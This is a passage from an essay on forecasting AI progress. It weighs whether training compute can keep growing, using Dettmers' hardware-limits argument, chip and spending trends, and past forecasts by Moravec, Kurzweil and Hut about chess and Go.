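Slower growth in computing power changes the forecast by 0.19 to 0.31 degrees, while a different curve or slope changes it by at most 0.21 degrees. So even in a field with a long record, a forecaster should put at least as much effort into predicting the input as into choosing the shape of the curve.

### Can the input keep growing?

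Forecasts of compute, AI's main input, have been wrong before. According to CSET's *AI and Compute*, the compute used by the top models doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or about 11.5-fold growth a year. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Over eight years, compute would grow 300 million-fold at the older rate and 390,000-fold at the newer one. Under logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of output, so a forecaster who extrapolated the older trend would have expected nearly three of those additions too many.

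Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks this growth is close to its limits. His December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most kinds of work. In a passage reproduced in *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025), he complains that people discuss scaling and better hardware as abstract ideas, when "computation is physical".

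He first claims that linear improvements need exponential resources. He then argues that the resources can't keep growing, because processors have to fetch data from memory, and a larger memory is farther away and therefore slower. Faster arithmetic helps little if the processor is waiting for data. He concludes that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, won't improve meaningfully.

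The first part of the argument agrees with the base rate. But slow returns alone don't imply that AI will fall short of any particular level. It would fall short only if reaching that level took more tenfold increases than are still possible, and neither number is known with any confidence. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim about hardware.

Dan Fu, who leads work on GPU software at Together AI, disputed that claim, and the company's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his reply. Advanced training runs often use only about 20 per cent of the chips' theoretical speed, and finished models often use less than 10 per cent when answering questions. Better software and less precise arithmetic could recover some of the unused speed. Fu also points out that current models were trained on older chips, so the benefits of the newest chips have yet to appear.

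Together AI has a commercial interest in this optimism, but the figures are useful. Using the chips fully would make training at most five times faster, which is about one year's growth in training compute at the recent rate. This gain can happen only once, so it can delay the effects of a hardware slowdown but can't replace continued growth. The potential gain for answering questions is more than tenfold, but it is also one-off.

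Readers of the essay raised other objections. In a discussion on frontpage, one commenter argued that companies could connect more GPUs. That would increase compute, but it would require the kind of exponential spending that Dettmers expects to become unaffordable. Another reader, in *Comments on: Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), thought Dettmers should have considered analogue chips, which might be orders of magnitude more efficient. Nobody has used such chips to train a leading model, so they belong in the last step of the procedure, as a possible change of method.

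So far, the evidence from 2026 contradicts the strongest form of his claim about hardware. Heffernan cites an Epoch AI estimate from August that chip performance per dollar has risen by about 49 per cent a year since 2023. According to a study he also cites, the speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs in 16-bit arithmetic has doubled every 1.43 years.

The way chip companies achieved these gains supports Dettmers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that specialised designs had allowed continued improvement, at least temporarily, but that performance gains had generally come with higher prices and greater energy use. In *The Reticle Limit*, Anderson (2026) examines a recent generation of AI chips marketed as a 30-fold improvement. He calculates that the gain is about 18-fold without a one-time accounting change, and that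 the hardware itself improved by only 47 per cent. A forecaster should therefore not use advertised speedups as the growth rate of the input.

Training compute could keep growing for a while even if chips stopped getting faster. Heffernan reports that since 2018 the number of chips used for training has grown about 1.7-fold a year, the length of training runs 1.5-fold and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. Together they give 3.6-fold growth a year, less than the fivefold rate he reports since 2020. Without faster chips, growth would fall to about 2.6-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take 2.5 years instead of 1.8.

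The other sources have limits too. If training runs lengthened 1.5-fold a year, a three-month run would become a 15-month run after four years, and the model's design might be out of date by the end of it. The number of chips depends on spending. If spending and run lengths stopped growing, better performance per dollar would still increase compute by 49 per cent a year, and a tenfold increase would take almost six years.

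Suppose that each year compute grows fivefold, better algorithms add another three- to sixfold gain, and the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 15 points. If compute growth fell to 49 per cent a year and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the index would still rise by 8 to 10 points a year instead of 15. The rise would probably be smaller than that, because research on algorithms also needs compute.

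Spending was still rising in 2026. In a March interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel discussed his company's forecast that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft would together invest $600 billion that year. Tom's Hardware later put their plans at about $725 billion, 77 per cent more than in 2025. The interviewer calculated that $600 billion would rent almost 50 gigawatts of computing for a year, far more than anyone could install in 2026. Much of the money therefore pays for capacity in later years, so investment is an early indicator of compute but a poor measure of its current growth.

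There is less agreement about which shortage will matter most. Patel expects the main constraint by 2030 to be ASML, the company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chip patterns, and thinks the United States will have enough electricity. Heffernan thinks electricity may be the limiting factor. A forecaster can expect growth to slow eventually without settling this, but when it slows depends on how quickly people can build factories or power plants.

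Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* tried to calculate the limit of chip speed directly. Its model, fitted to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, predicts that progress will stop between 2027 and 2035, when transistors can't shrink further. GPUs would then perform 10^14 to 10^15 single-precision operations a second. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming chip from 2025, already reaches the lower figure. Another tenfold increase would take about five and a half years at the rate Heffernan reports for data-centre GPUs in similar arithmetic. Dettmers may therefore prove right about conventional GPUs within a decade, although AI developers can also gain speed by using less precise arithmetic.

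The year's progress in software doesn't directly refute his prediction about AGI, because his definition includes physical work by robots. He also thinks current AI is very useful. *The End of GPU Scaling?* (Turck, 2026) sums up his advice on AI agents as "use agents or be left behind".

### Forecasts based on hardware trends

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need to perform 10 trillion operations a second. He expected, from the trend in computing costs, that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030. The hardware arrived early. Virginia Tech built a machine of about that speed for roughly $5 million in 2003, and by 2017 a $700 graphics card could match it.

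No humanlike machine followed in 2003. Moravec had forecast the input well but had much less evidence about how much input the output would need or how soon suitable software would follow. His date of 2030 is harder to dismiss, because AI systems have become far more capable since cheap hardware passed his threshold. But those systems needed enormous training runs as well as fast hardware, so even if his 2030 forecast proves correct, it would only partly support his reasoning.

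The inventor Ray Kurzweil based one forecast on output and another on input. In 1990, he extrapolated the ratings of chess programs and predicted that a computer would beat the best human player by 2000. Deep Blue did so in 1997. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that by 2019 a $1,000 computer would match the human brain, which he estimated performs 20 million billion calculations a second. Graphics cards at about that price fell short by a factor of roughly 200 to 1,500, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. The chess forecast had the advantage of a measured output and a clear target, the champion's rating.

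Deep Blue's developers had a similar advantage when they planned their hardware. They estimated that each tenfold increase in speed would add 200 Elo points, fairly close to the historical slope of 242. They were also forecasting only a short way beyond machines they had already built, which is much safer than extrapolating over several decades.

In *Cracking Go* (2007), Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue's chips, predicted that the kind of intensive search Deep Blue used could produce a world-champion-level Go program within ten years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol nine years later, but it relied on neural networks to choose and evaluate moves, and it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. Because Hsu was largely wrong about the method, his success in predicting the date is weak evidence that hardware trends alone can predict such milestones.

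Other forecasters expected too little progress. In 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go. He was wrong by at least 80 years, but a careful extrapolation at the time could have given a similar answer. Suppose the best programs were then 2,500 Elo points below the champion, a plausible gap if they played like weak club players. The table shows how long it would take to close that gap under different assumptions.

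| Assumption | Elo points per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue team's slope, with computing growth from chess | 28 | 89 |
| Deep Blue team's slope, with computing growth from Go | 58 | 43 |
| Later fitted slope for Go, with computing growth from Go | 71 | 35 |
| What happened by 2016 | about 130 | 19 |

The first row is close to Hut's estimate of a hundred years. Go programmers then increased their computing power much faster than chess programmers had, which accounts for more than half of the error. Better methods account for most of the rest, since even the slope fitted with hindsight would have put the victory in 2032. A forecaster in 1997 who had considered that computing power might grow faster and that methods might change would have given a wide range of dates that included 2016.

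Recent sceptics have made similar mistakes about AI. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites weak results on the ARC-AGI puzzles as part of its evidence and describes progress as slow and incremental. By July 2026, a model had scored 98 per cent on the original puzzles. That removes some of the evidence for the 2030 prediction, though it doesn't refute it. A low score on a new benchmark is particularly poor evidence of a long wait, because scores often follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first and then quickly.

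Such a forecast is better presented as conditional on the input. In *Will scaling work?*, Dwarkesh Patel (2023) wrote that if developers could keep scaling language models and keep getting better and more general performance, there was reason to expect powerful AI by 2040 or much sooner. If not, he thought it would take much longer. Readers who see both cases know to watch whether the input keeps growing and whether the returns hold up.

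These examples can't show how often forecasts based on hardware fail. People remember Hut's hundred years because it was so wrong and Kurzweil's chess prediction because it was nearly right, but many less striking forecasts have been forgotten. Nagy and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their rules on the whole record of each technology. Nobody has a comparable record of predictions about machine capabilities, so forecasters must choose the width of their range without a reliable error rate.
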